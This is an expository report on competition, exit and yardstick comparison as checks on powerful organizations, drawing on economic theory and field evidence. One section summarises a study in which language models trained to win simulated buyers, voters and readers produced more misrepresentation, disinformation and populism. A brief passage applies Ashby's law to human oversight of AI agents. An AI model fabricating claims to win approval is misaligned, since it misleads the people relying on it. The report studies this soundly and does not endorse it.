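# Competition, exit and yardstick comparison as discipline on powerful organizations

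## Judging an organization without understanding how it works

Competition, exit and yardstick comparison put pressure on an organization from outside without telling it how to work. Under competition, rivals who do the job better or more cheaply take its business. Exit means leaving, as when customers buy elsewhere, staff resign or users switch. (Complaining or pressing for change from within is called voice.) In yardstick comparison, someone with power over the organization, usually a regulator, bases what it may earn on how similar organizations perform. People can use any of these devices without being able to run the organization themselves. For example, a family can move its savings to another bank without having an opinion on how banks manage risk.

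Economists say that competition, exit and yardstick comparison discipline an organization when they make it perform better or lose something, without anyone telling it how to do its work. This discipline matters most where outsiders cannot understand the work, as with hospitals, water networks, railways and now the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models.

The standard description of this situation is a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more about how. Shareholders are principals to a company's managers, and a regulator acting for the public is a principal to the company it regulates. The principal sees the results but not how hard the agent tried or how difficult the job was, so a bad result may be due to laziness or bad luck.

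Armstrong and Sappington (2005) explain in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* that a firm knows more than its regulator because it has more resources, manages production all the time and deals directly with customers. Some of what the regulator can't see is hidden information about the firm's circumstances, such as how high its costs have to be or how much customers want the product, which textbooks call adverse selection. The rest is hidden action, or moral hazard, which concerns the firm's conduct, such as how diligently managers work to cut costs.

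### One cost figure, then a second

Take a water company, the only one in its district, that reports a cost of 12 per unit of water. The regulator learns little from this. The 12 is a sum of three things:

cost = what a well-run company would spend on that ground + luck + slack

Luck covers events such as a dry summer or a burst main, and can be negative. Slack is avoidable waste or low effort that an outsider cannot see directly. A superbly run company with old pipes in rocky hills might have a cost of 12, and so might a company with new pipes on flat land whose managers never ask a contractor for a second quote.

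Suppose the regulator has to set a price on this evidence alone. If it allows 12, customers pay for whatever waste the figure contains, and managers learn that higher spending raises the price they can charge. If it allows only 9, a wasteful company's customers save 3 a unit, but an honest company on hard ground goes bankrupt. A fully informed regulator would not face this dilemma. In the simplest case that Armstrong and Sappington consider, with one product and no public money to pay the firm, it would set the price equal to average cost. In practice, it is difficult to find out what a competent firm's average cost would be.

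The loss to society also depends on where the extra 3 goes. Armstrong and Sappington's regulator tries to maximize S + αR, where S is the benefit to consumers, R is the firm's profit, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on profit. If the company's true cost is 9 but it claims 12, the 3 moves from customers to shareholders, and society loses (1 − α) × 3 by this measure. If managers let the true cost rise to 12, the only benefit from the extra 3 is whatever comfort the managers took, so society loses nearly all of it. A regulator that sees only the 12 cannot tell which has happened.

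A second water company, in the next valley, on similar ground and under the same weather, reports a cost of 9. Subtracting one company's cost from the other's cancels the effects of ground and weather, leaving the difference in slack, plus any luck that affected only one of them. The regulator can then reasonably suspect a slack of 3 in the first company without learning anything about pumps.

The difference of 3 may not equal the first company's waste. The second company may be wasteful too, and if it wastes 2, the first wastes 5. The comparison also assumes that the companies work under similar conditions. If the first company's pipes are older and their age adds 2 to its costs, only 1 of the 3 remains suspect. And if both sets of managers have the same bad habits, or agree to take things easy, both companies report 12 and the difference is zero even though both are wasteful.

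In what economists call relative performance evaluation, a principal judges or pays an agent by comparing its results with those of others in similar conditions. A tournament pays agents only by rank. In regulatory yardstick competition, a regulator sets a monopoly's price from the costs of similar firms elsewhere instead of the monopoly's own costs.

### Why looking inside runs out

The alternative is to send in inspectors, as regulators do. Inspection helps, but there is a general argument from cybernetics, the study of control in machines, animals and societies, that an overseer much smaller than the thing it oversees will always fall short. The argument comes from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

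Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs enough different responses to meet the different disturbances it has to counter. He derives it from a game. One player, the disturbance, picks a row in a table. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Let the table have nine rows and three columns, with no outcome appearing twice in the same column. If the regulator always picks the same column, nine disturbances give nine different outcomes. If it uses all three columns as cleverly as possible, it can make three rows at a time come out alike, and so reduce the nine outcomes to three. No strategy gets below three. In general the number of outcomes cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses or, measured in logarithms,

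V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

where V stands for variety. Since this is a fact about arrangements in a table, no new machine or management method can overturn it.

The limit also applies to information, because a regulator has to notice things before it can respond to them. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's intelligence comes through ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. The signallers can send 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's variety is ten million, so no general, however able, could respond to most of what the enemy does. Ashby draws the same conclusion for an economist or ecologist managing a very large system. With fixed capacity, the regulator can choose what to control and what to neglect, but it cannot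 raise the total it can control by reorganizing itself.

Some writers now apply the law to AI. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes a way for companies to govern AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy. It assumes that the variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with their number, tools and freedom, while human capacity stays fixed. It concludes that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", and that a company should not deploy agents until it has multiplied its overseers' capacity enough to match the agents when they are busiest.

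That reads the law too strongly. The bound of three outcomes depended on every disturbance needing its own response. Ashby himself relaxed this requirement. If several disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response, the regulator needs correspondingly fewer responses. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium, which can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. The popular version of the law, in which the controller must always have at least as much variety as the disturbances, is false in general. An overseer who cares only whether the water is clean and cheap has far less to counter than one who wants every valve in the right position. Still, a regulator with fifty staff overseeing a company with five thousand is in roughly the general's position.

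### How competition seems to get round the limit

Ashby lists ways a small regulator can cope with a large system. It can lower its standards, enlarge its capacity, or find a constraint, meaning that the disturbances are not independent of one another, so there are fewer to deal with than it first appeared. When capacity is fixed and standards have to stay where they are, he calls the discovery of a constraint the regulator's only hope.

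The second water company provides such a constraint. Weather and geology, which seemed to vary the first company's costs in endless ways, move both companies' costs together, so the regulator can remove their effect by subtracting one company's costs from the other's. Economists call a circumstance that affects all the results at once a common shock.

Ashby also observed that a regulator can create a second regulator whose capacity is not limited by its own. Rivals and customers can serve as that second regulator. In a town with bakeries, for example, the government needs only to license five bakers. Several thousand customers then check the bread every morning, and each baker watches the other four for weaknesses to exploit. Together they notice and respond to far more than a bread inspectorate could. This is consistent with the law of requisite variety because the variety comes from people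 the overseer does not employ and need not understand.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version inside a single firm. A delivery company sets constraints and incentives, such as a bonus for reaching a delivery target, and leaves the many decisions on the road to its drivers. The paper also distinguishes intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will actually do. Only effective variety counts towards control. The distinction applies to customers too. A bank's customers could in principle punish any lapse by leaving, but if most of them never do, the bank faces very little effective variety.

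### Hayek's discovery procedure

So far the overseer has wanted to find out how much of the 12 is slack. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist, made a more radical argument for competition, in which nobody knows beforehand what there is to find. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) pointed out that if we assume we have all the relevant information, the best use of resources is a problem of pure logic. His 1968 lecture in Kiel, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002), used this point to criticize textbook economics. It argued that if anyone had all the data that economic theory takes as given, competition would be a wasteful way of adjusting to them. We hold races, examinations and tenders because we do not know who will win. Hayek saw competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or at least unused.

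Hayek includes among these facts which goods are scarce, which things are goods at all, and who can make them most cheaply. Much of the knowledge involved is an ability to spot particular opportunities, which a person could not write down for a government agency and can use only when prices show what buyers want and how urgently. The process works because plans based on wrong guesses fail and people revise them. Hayek contrasts this with a single organization, where only the managers' knowledge can affect decisions and everyone must serve one ranking of aims.

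In the water example, the regulator did not know that 9 was possible. Perhaps nobody did until the second company tried a new way of finding leaks. Before then, an inspector could have compared the first company's practice with the best known practice and found no fault.

Hayek's account also implies that competition puts little pressure on a firm well ahead of its rivals. Competition pushes the price down to what the next-best producer could offer, he writes, and a firm whose costs are far below that level can keep large profits. Suppose the leading firm could produce at 6 and its nearest rival at 9. The leader can charge just under 9, or it can let its own cost rise towards 9 and still lose no customers.

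Hayek says the claim that competition discovers things cannot be tested in the interesting cases, where we do not know the facts beforehand and so cannot say what share of them competition found. We can only check whether societies that use competition for this purpose do better than others, and he thinks history shows that they do. But such societies differ in many other ways as well, so the general claim is less well supported than his confidence suggests. Narrower claims, such as that a hospital's death rate falls when a rival opens nearby, can be tested with ordinary evidence.

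A second difficulty is that what competition discovers may not serve the overseer's aims. Hayek acknowledges that the market serves no single ranking of aims and does not ensure that more important needs are met before less important ones. He defends it because it improves the prospects of people nobody can name in advance. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, starts from the same unpredictability but argues that if nobody can foresee the consequences of competition through innovation, nobody can be sure that they serve the common good, and the case for rejecting environmental or redistributive concerns outright loses its force. The disagreement matters to an overseer with a definite purpose. Someone who wants cheap bread can rely on competition among bakers, but on Hayek's own account the market does not guarantee a particular aim such as keeping lead out of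 children's drinking water.

### Four conditions

The argument that people can discipline an organization without understanding how it works can be stated more exactly as four conditions. This arrangement is the report's own, based on the reasoning above, and later sections test each condition against theory and field evidence.

1. Results are visible to someone who can act on them. Customers notice a high bill. They do not taste lead, and a chemist who finds it but has no power over the company does not discipline anybody.
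2. A usable alternative exists. Another supplier's pipes have to reach the house, and the cost of changing has to be low enough that people do change.
3. The comparators, the organizations against which the overseer measures this one, are independent. Their failures have separate causes, so that one can reveal another's.
4. What is rewarded is what the principal wants. A company can get from 12 to 9 by finding leaks or by putting off repairs for ten years, and in the first year the two look the same.

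Independence is the easiest of these to misunderstand, because good comparators must also be alike. The water example worked because the two companies had the same ground and weather, so comparing them revealed the difference in their slack. If one contractor had laid bad pipes for both, the comparison would have hidden that shared mistake.

The devices depend on these conditions to different degrees. Exit by customers depends most on the alternative. Yardstick pricing can work even when a household has only one supplier, because the regulator can put pressure on the company through the price, but it depends heavily on independent comparators. Every device needs a reward that matches what the principal wants, and stronger pressure makes a mismatch worse. For example, the harder a regulator pushes down the price, the more a company gains by putting off repairs.

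## How the loss of customers constrains a firm

Customers who leave a firm discipline it in three ways, and people who argue for competition often fail to distinguish them. First, the firm immediately loses revenue. Second, badly run firms that keep losing customers shrink and close, so better-run firms make up more of the industry. Third, managers who expect this to happen may reduce their own slack beforehand. An overseer needs to know which of these is at work, because each depends on different people seeing and understanding different things.

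### Lost revenue

A bakery that sells 1,000 loaves a day at 3 each takes in 3,000. It spends 1,000 on ingredients and 1,800 on rent, wages and loan repayments, which stay the same however much it sells, so it makes a profit of 200. If one customer in ten goes elsewhere, it sells 900 loaves, takes in 2,700, spends 900 on ingredients, and makes no profit. The customers who stay also benefit from whatever the baker does to win the others back, even though they may never look at another bakery, provided the baker can't treat the two groups differently.

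To leave a bakery, customers only need to compare two loaves and two prices, and nobody has to decide that the bakery deserves punishment. But the baker loses no business over adulterated flour if customers can't taste it, as with the lead in the water, or over a chimney that pollutes the air of people who buy their bread elsewhere.

Lost revenue also penalizes a firm but does not force it to change. A baker with savings can tolerate it for a long time, and a stubborn or confused one may never work out what to change.

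### Selection

An industry can improve even if no firm in it responds to the penalty. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected to the usual assumption that firms maximize profits. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible results, and the one with the better average may also carry a bigger risk of loss, so the goal of maximizing profit does not tell a firm which to choose. Alchian set motives aside and argued that the firms that survive are those that actually make a profit, whether through reasoning or by accident.

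He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, even though no traveller knew where the petrol was and none changed course. Industry averages can change in the same way. If two bakeries of equal size have costs of 9 and 12, the average is 10.5. When the bakery with higher costs closes and the other takes over its customers, the average falls to 9, although neither baker has learned to cut costs.

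Selection therefore works even if nobody inside the firm understands why it is gaining or losing customers, as long as customers recognize the better offer and nobody rescues the worse firm from its losses.

For selection to reduce waste, firms also have to differ in how much they waste. Alchian pointed out that a firm only needs to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. If every firm wastes 3 per unit, selection does not reduce the waste.

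Luck also affects which firms survive. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. The number of remaining pairs falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the time, so a hundred times as long leaves about a tenth as many. A firm's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence of good management unless we know how many firms started out with it and what risks they took.

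### Pressure on managers

The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly rents is a quiet life". Backus (2020), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, recounts how economists struggled to explain this idea. A monopolist that cuts its costs by a dollar keeps the dollar, so it is not obvious why it should care less about costs than a firm with rivals. Most explanations start from the fact that a firm's owners often do not run it.

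Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, considered what happens when something lowers all firms' costs together. For example, the owners of one firm might expect a profit of 2 a unit and check nothing else, when the price is 12 and the lowest achievable cost is 10. Cheaper energy then lowers the achievable cost to 8. If only this firm benefits, the price stays at 12, and its managers can let costs drift back up to 10 and still deliver the 2. If every firm benefits, the firms that do pursue profit expand, and the price falls to, say, 10. The easy-going managers must now get costs down to 8 to deliver the 2, even if their owners don't know that energy got cheaper. Here the common shock, which the water regulator had to subtract to judge each company, removes the managers' room for slack.

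This result depends on what managers want. Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, made a different assumption about managers' preferences and found that competition can increase managerial slack. He concluded that economists did not yet understand the precise mechanism.

Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, identified two opposing effects of competition on managers' effort. More competition makes a firm more likely to go into liquidation, and managers who fear this work harder. But competition also reduces the firm's profits, which can give the owners less reason to pay for hard work. The invented numbers below show how these effects combine. Managers could find a saving of 3 a unit, but the effort is a burden they value at 100. Fear of closure offsets part of this burden, and the owners would have to cover the rest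 with a bonus.

| Rivals | Units the firm sells | Owners' gain from the saving | What avoiding closure is worth to managers | Bonus needed | Do owners pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90 | 0 | 100 | No |
| One | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Five | 6 | 18 | 70 | 30 | No |

The managers make the effort when there is one rival, but not when there are none or five. In Schmidt's own example, effort may likewise rise as competitors enter a monopoly market, but it eventually falls when competition becomes too intense. If avoiding closure were worth 100 to the managers, they would make the effort without a bonus, so the outcome depends on whether the danger of closure grows faster than the prize shrinks. Schmidt also describes natural circumstances in which more competition always reduces slack.

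Some evidence on how owners react comes from the sudden rise of the pound in 1996, which increased competition more in some British sectors than in others, depending on how open they were to trade. Cuñat and Guadalupe (2005), in *How Does Product Market Competition Shape Incentive Contracts?*, compared changes in pay across these sectors and found that more competition made pay more sensitive to performance, especially for executives. So at that level of competition, shrinking profits did not stop owners from paying for results, although the finding is about contracts, not how hard anyone worked.

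Rivals may also make slack easier to see. In *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor* (1983), Farrell uses a numerical example to show that a monopoly can waste a substantial amount because its top managers cannot be compared with those at other firms.

Pressure on managers requires more of insiders than selection does. Owners have to see at least the profit figure, and managers have to know, or find out, where the waste is, but customers and regulators need to know neither.

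### What happened in British industry and American concrete

The belief that competition makes firms more productive long had little support. In *Competition and corporate performance*, a working paper on British manufacturers, Nickell (1993) described both the theory and the evidence as "very thin". The published version, *Competition and Corporate Performance* (1996), covers about 670 British companies. Nickell found that total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) grew significantly faster in companies that had more competitors or earned lower rents (profits above the competitive level).

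This is a correlation, and any of the three mechanisms could produce it. The raw figures may also understate the effect of competition, because a very productive firm can deter rivals and so appear to face little competition.

Backus tried to separate the mechanisms by studying ready-mix concrete, which begins to harden in the truck. Plants can serve only nearby building sites, so the United States has hundreds of local markets for nearly the same product. The census recorded output in cubic yards, so a plant could not look productive merely by charging high prices. Backus used the censuses of 1982, 1987 and 1992, with about 7,400 plant records in some 300 markets, and measured competition by the number of plants per square mile. Because productive plants can deter rivals, he relied on the differences in plant density predicted by building permits and local road spending, which bring more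 plants to an area but hardly depend on how well any one plant is run.

A one-standard-deviation increase in competition, which here means somewhat more than twice as many plants per square mile, raised output from the same inputs by 3.98%. Improvement within plants accounted for 3.39 percentage points, the closure of weak plants for 0.34, and a shift of sales towards better plants for 0.25.

The census contains only surviving plants, which made it difficult to tell how much competition improved plants and how much it closed the less productive ones. Backus assumed that a plant learns how productive it is by producing, and closes if it finds its productivity is below some threshold. Under this assumption, he could account for selection by controlling for a plant's productivity in the previous census, and attribute the rest of competition's effect to change within plants. His estimate of the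 selection effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The method also makes the strong assumption that a plant's own choices do not affect how its underlying productivity develops, so Backus added a test that does not need it. Competition raised productivity about as much at the ninth decile as at the first. If competition worked only by driving out weak plants, it would have raised productivity at the bottom of the range but not at the top.

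About a third of plants disappeared between one census and the next, and earlier work had found that the less productive ones were still more likely to do so. Backus found that competition did not noticeably strengthen this tendency. Other industries may differ. He cites an estimate that shifts of sales towards better producers made up about a third of the average industry's productivity change between 1977 and 1987.

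The 4% is also small compared with the differences between plants. The standard deviation of their log productivity was 0.27, or very roughly 27%, though some of that will be measurement error. Many poorly performing plants evidently had rivals close by. As for how plants improved, Backus found that those in denser markets used more management hours relative to production hours and earned more of their revenue from concrete. He suggests that managers there had less room for slack. His explanation fits these findings, but specializing may simply be easier where there is a lot of building.

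### Iron ore after the Brazilian offers

Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, was able to look inside the firms, in a case where the danger was much greater. For nearly a century the mines around the Great Lakes had sold iron ore to the region's steelworks without foreign competition, because shipping ore from elsewhere cost too much. Figures from 1994 give an idea of how much room this left them. Brazilian ore sold for $38.03 a ton in Europe, after a voyage that cost $6.50. The voyage to Chicago cost $24.35. A Brazilian producer would prefer Chicago only if the price there was above

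38.03 + (24.35 − 6.50) = $55.88

so the local mines could charge nearly half as much again as the European price before a rival turned up. Steel production in Europe and America collapsed after 1979, the European price of ore fell, and this ceiling fell with it. By 1984 importers were offering Brazilian ore in Chicago and Cleveland at $12 to $15 a ton below the price of Minnesota ore.

Output per hour in Minnesota's pellet mines, which produce a processed form of iron ore, showed little trend in the 1970s but more than doubled between 1980 and 1987. In every year of that period, mine closures accounted for at most 7% of the gain since 1980, and improvement within mines accounted for at least 73%. Schmitz found that new technology, changes in scale and a more skilled workforce each explained little of the gain.

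Most of the gain came from changing work rules. Under the old rules, machine operators could not do simple repairs or even help with them. Repair workers were divided into nearly 30 job classes and could do only the jobs in their own class, so machines stood idle while everyone waited for the right person. The mines found in their own studies that they needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators who took on such repairs. Steelmakers only had to see that one ton of ore cost more than another, without knowing anything about the work rules.

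Part of the mines' savings came from cuts in miners' pay and in town taxes on ore, which moved money from one group to another rather than reducing waste. Schmitz doubts that the old work rules were simply a benefit miners had won, since workers who wanted idle time had no reason to want idle machines. He thinks it more likely that the rules lasted because the groups could not agree on how to divide the savings from changing them, or did not trust one another to keep an agreement.

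The slump in steel and the Brazilian offers came at the same time, so the effects of the new rival and the collapse in demand cannot be fully separated in this case. Galdon Sanchez and Schmitz (2000), in *Threats to Industry Survival and Labor Productivity*, compared countries and found little or no productivity gain over the decade where mines faced no threat of closure. This supports the idea that the threat of closure drove the change, whether it came from the new rival or from falling demand.

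Minnesota had eight pellet mines in 1980, but having that many had not changed the work rules. The mine that the steel company Inland opened in the late 1970s had essentially the same union contract and local taxes as the others. A steelmaker that switched mines would still pay for idle machines, so the pressure to change had to come from producers that did not share these local arrangements.

Pressure to improve can also come from a firm's owners. The Australian iron ore industry was in no danger when new owners took over the Robe River mine. In 1986 they replaced the senior managers and abolished the restrictive work rules, despite resistance from the union and the regional government. Over the next five years output rose by about 75% and labour productivity tripled. No other Australian mine followed for many years.

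## When competition rewards the wrong result

The steelmakers who considered Brazilian ore wanted cheap ore, so they put pressure on the Minnesota mines to cut costs. That suited anyone else who cared about waste in the mines. But competition pushes a firm toward whatever the people choosing between firms reward, and sometimes they reward what an overseer wants to prevent.

Suppose a firm can add a safeguard that costs 1 a unit and prevents harm worth 5. If the harm falls on buyers who can see whether the safeguard is there, they will pay up to 5 more for it, and a firm that omits it loses them. But if buyers cannot judge the quality even after using the product, the careful firm has to charge 1 more for something that looks the same as its rival's product, so it loses customers. Surgery can have this problem, because a patient who recovers from an operation rarely learns whether she needed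 it.

The harm may fall on people who are neither buyers nor sellers, which economists call an externality. Buyers may know about the harm and still choose the cheaper product because someone else bears the loss. Some buyers want the bad result and would pay to have a safeguard left out.

Good information helps in the first of these situations, where buyers care about quality but cannot see it. It helps much less with an externality. Where buyers want the bad result, it can do harm by showing them where to get it.

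### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires motorists to have their cars' emissions tested, and it licenses private garages, dealers and petrol stations to do it. Motorists choose the station and want their cars to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. The state also fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price but could compete by being lenient. Passing a car tends to bring its owner back for repairs. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year.

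In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points in the raw data, and by 0.09 after they controlled for mileage, age, make and model, year and neighbourhood. About 7,000 in every 100,000 cars failed, so one more rival meant 70 to 90 fewer failures, or roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed.

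Pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours at 442 stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a police department or an electricity company, and so have no customers to lose. This suggests that stations in crowded areas were not simply learning tricks from one another. Competition also had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to change stations. It increased leniency more at new stations, which had few regular customers, than at established ones.

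The effect was also stronger for cars whose results were easier to fake. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer just before the test, but this resets several indicators that show whether the computer has finished checking the engine. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from before 2001 and only one on newer cars, so the older cars were easier to pass this way.

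Bennett and his colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates rather than observing cheating, and rivals were not randomly assigned to stations. The effect of one more neighbour is also small compared with earlier estimates from California, Mexico and New York that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. This is not surprising, because a station with no neighbour within two blocks still has customers who can drive to the next town.

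### A third credit-rating agency

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to default. Bond issuers pay for most ratings, and investors use them for free. Investors want accurate ratings, but issuers prefer high ones because they can then borrow more cheaply. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the industry, and many policy makers thought more competition would improve it.

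Fitch, the third rating agency, issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew unevenly. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how competition from Fitch affected the ratings that Moody's and S&P issued.

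Where Fitch gained more market share, the older agencies' ratings rose and became less closely related to the yields that investors demanded on the bonds. S&P's ratings also predicted default less well. In one of Becker and Milbourn's estimates, firms rated speculative grade, the riskier category, were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

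Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation may explain this. Defaults are rare and often years away, so investors find out slowly whether an agency is accurate. An agency stays careful because it expects its reputation to bring many years of profitable business, and a new rival weakens that incentive by reducing those profits. Schmidt's managers lost their bonus for a similar reason, when competition left the owners with too little to gain. Issuers may also have shopped around for the highest rating, but few can have dropped a strict agency altogether, because Moody's and S&P rated practically every bond that Fitch did.

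Fitch might instead have grown fastest where ratings were getting worse for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its share and an industry's profits or demand for debt, and accounting ratios predicted default just as well where Fitch had a larger share, so those industries were probably not harder to judge. They also repeated the analysis with shares extrapolated from Fitch's 1995 position. The question is still not settled, because Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) accounted differently for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

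Even if Becker and Milbourn are right, it is debatable whether competition failed. Patterson (2014), in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, argues that it failed only if its purpose was accuracy. Competition gave the agencies' paying customers the higher ratings they wanted.

### Language models trained to win an audience

In New York and in the bond market, people chose to distort the results. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition could produce something similar in language models told to stay truthful. It used two small open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

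The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read both and picked the pitch they would buy from, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments on the two versions. Each training set had 1,024 items, and they tested the models on another 1,024.

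The trained models usually beat the untrained versions by a small margin. After training, Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check every message for five kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the percentage it flagged.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
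| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
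| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Bad behaviour increased in nine of the ten pairings of model and behaviour. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% even though its posts won more often after training. El and Zou's abstract omits this and reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, the paper's most striking number, which is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. The abstract also combines election figures from different models. The 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, while the accompanying rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are Qwen's, from a run in which Qwen gained only 2.4 points. Both models did get worse on both measures, so the abstract is right about the direction of the election result.

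Some of the changes are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 57% when it trained on winners, or about five more pitches with misrepresentations per thousand, and its pitches hardly won more often. The checks were also crude. GPT-4o counted a message as disinformation if it contained any figure that was not in the source. This rule caught a post that reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78, but it would also flag a true figure from elsewhere and miss a false claim without numbers. El and Zou checked 100 of the labels by hand and mostly agreed with them, except that GPT-4o missed a lot of unsafe encouragement.

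Populism and misrepresentation still increased when the simulated people, who had short biographies, were replaced with others described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

The researchers tested the results on real people once, for Llama's sales pitches. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), participants said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy, close to the result with simulated customers. This shows that the training made the pitches more appealing to humans, but not whether they would have noticed or minded the false claims.

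The experiment resembles a market in which buyers cannot judge quality. The simulated customers read two pitches and never handled the product, so they had no basis for penalizing one trained model that described a watch case as silicone, a detail absent from the product description. In an actual shop, some buyers would return the case and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalize fabrication. The experiment is therefore better evidence about one-off choices than about markets with repeat customers. Developers who tune a model to climb a public leaderboard, or who race to release the most capable one, may face a similar mismatch between what wins and what they ought to provide.

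### Who pays for safety

Firms that use AI models lose money when the models misbehave, so the market supplies some safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a theoretical model to work out how much. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to handle customers. If the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost through fines or damage to its reputation, and the provider does not.

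The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, each agency decides whether to add safety training of its own, and the agencies compete for customers. The cost to an agency of each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety data the provider collects and k is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, makes the provider's data less useful because it is less specific to travel. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents decline with more data, b is the accident cost that more training can remove, and a is everything else. An agency that adds any data of its own adds enough to bring the total to

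k + n^ρ = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is the price of a piece of data, and A is how much the agency's profit rises when its unit cost falls by 1. If the provider does more, each agency does correspondingly less.

Tsoy finds that the agencies choose more safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. With five agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cost saving is worth 2.3 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the industry. If β is 1, each agency then aims for about one and a half times the level of safety that would maximize industry profits.

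The provider may buy too little safety data, because its safety training helps every agency but it has to bargain for its reward. Under a subscription fee, a provider with half the bargaining power keeps half of the gain from extra safety and pays all of the cost. If ρ is also 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies still add some of their own. In that case total safety doesn't fall, but the agencies pay separately for what the provider could have done once for all of them. If the provider does enough that the agencies add nothing, a shortfall on its part does reduce safety. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay the provider to do more, but one-to-one bargaining over fees doesn't lead to that.

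Competition among the agencies gives each a reason to be safer than the others. But having more agencies also reduces each one's profit, so each has less to gain from cutting accidents.

For an overseer, the most important parameter is b, which includes only the accident costs that reach the agencies. If β is 1 and the agencies bear a quarter of the preventable harm, they aim for half as much safety data as they would if they bore all of it. Their calculation leaves out harm to people who never learn what went wrong or who have no claim against anybody. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, assumes that AI does not drive any firm out of the market, and does not test the model on data. The conclusion that competition encourages safety therefore applies to mistakes that are fairly common and that somebody makes the firm pay for.

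### Repairing the reward

Defenders of competition reply that these failures come from what competition rewards, and that governments can change the rewards by improving buyers' information, imposing liability for harm, or setting minimum standards. Each remedy requires an overseer to know different things.

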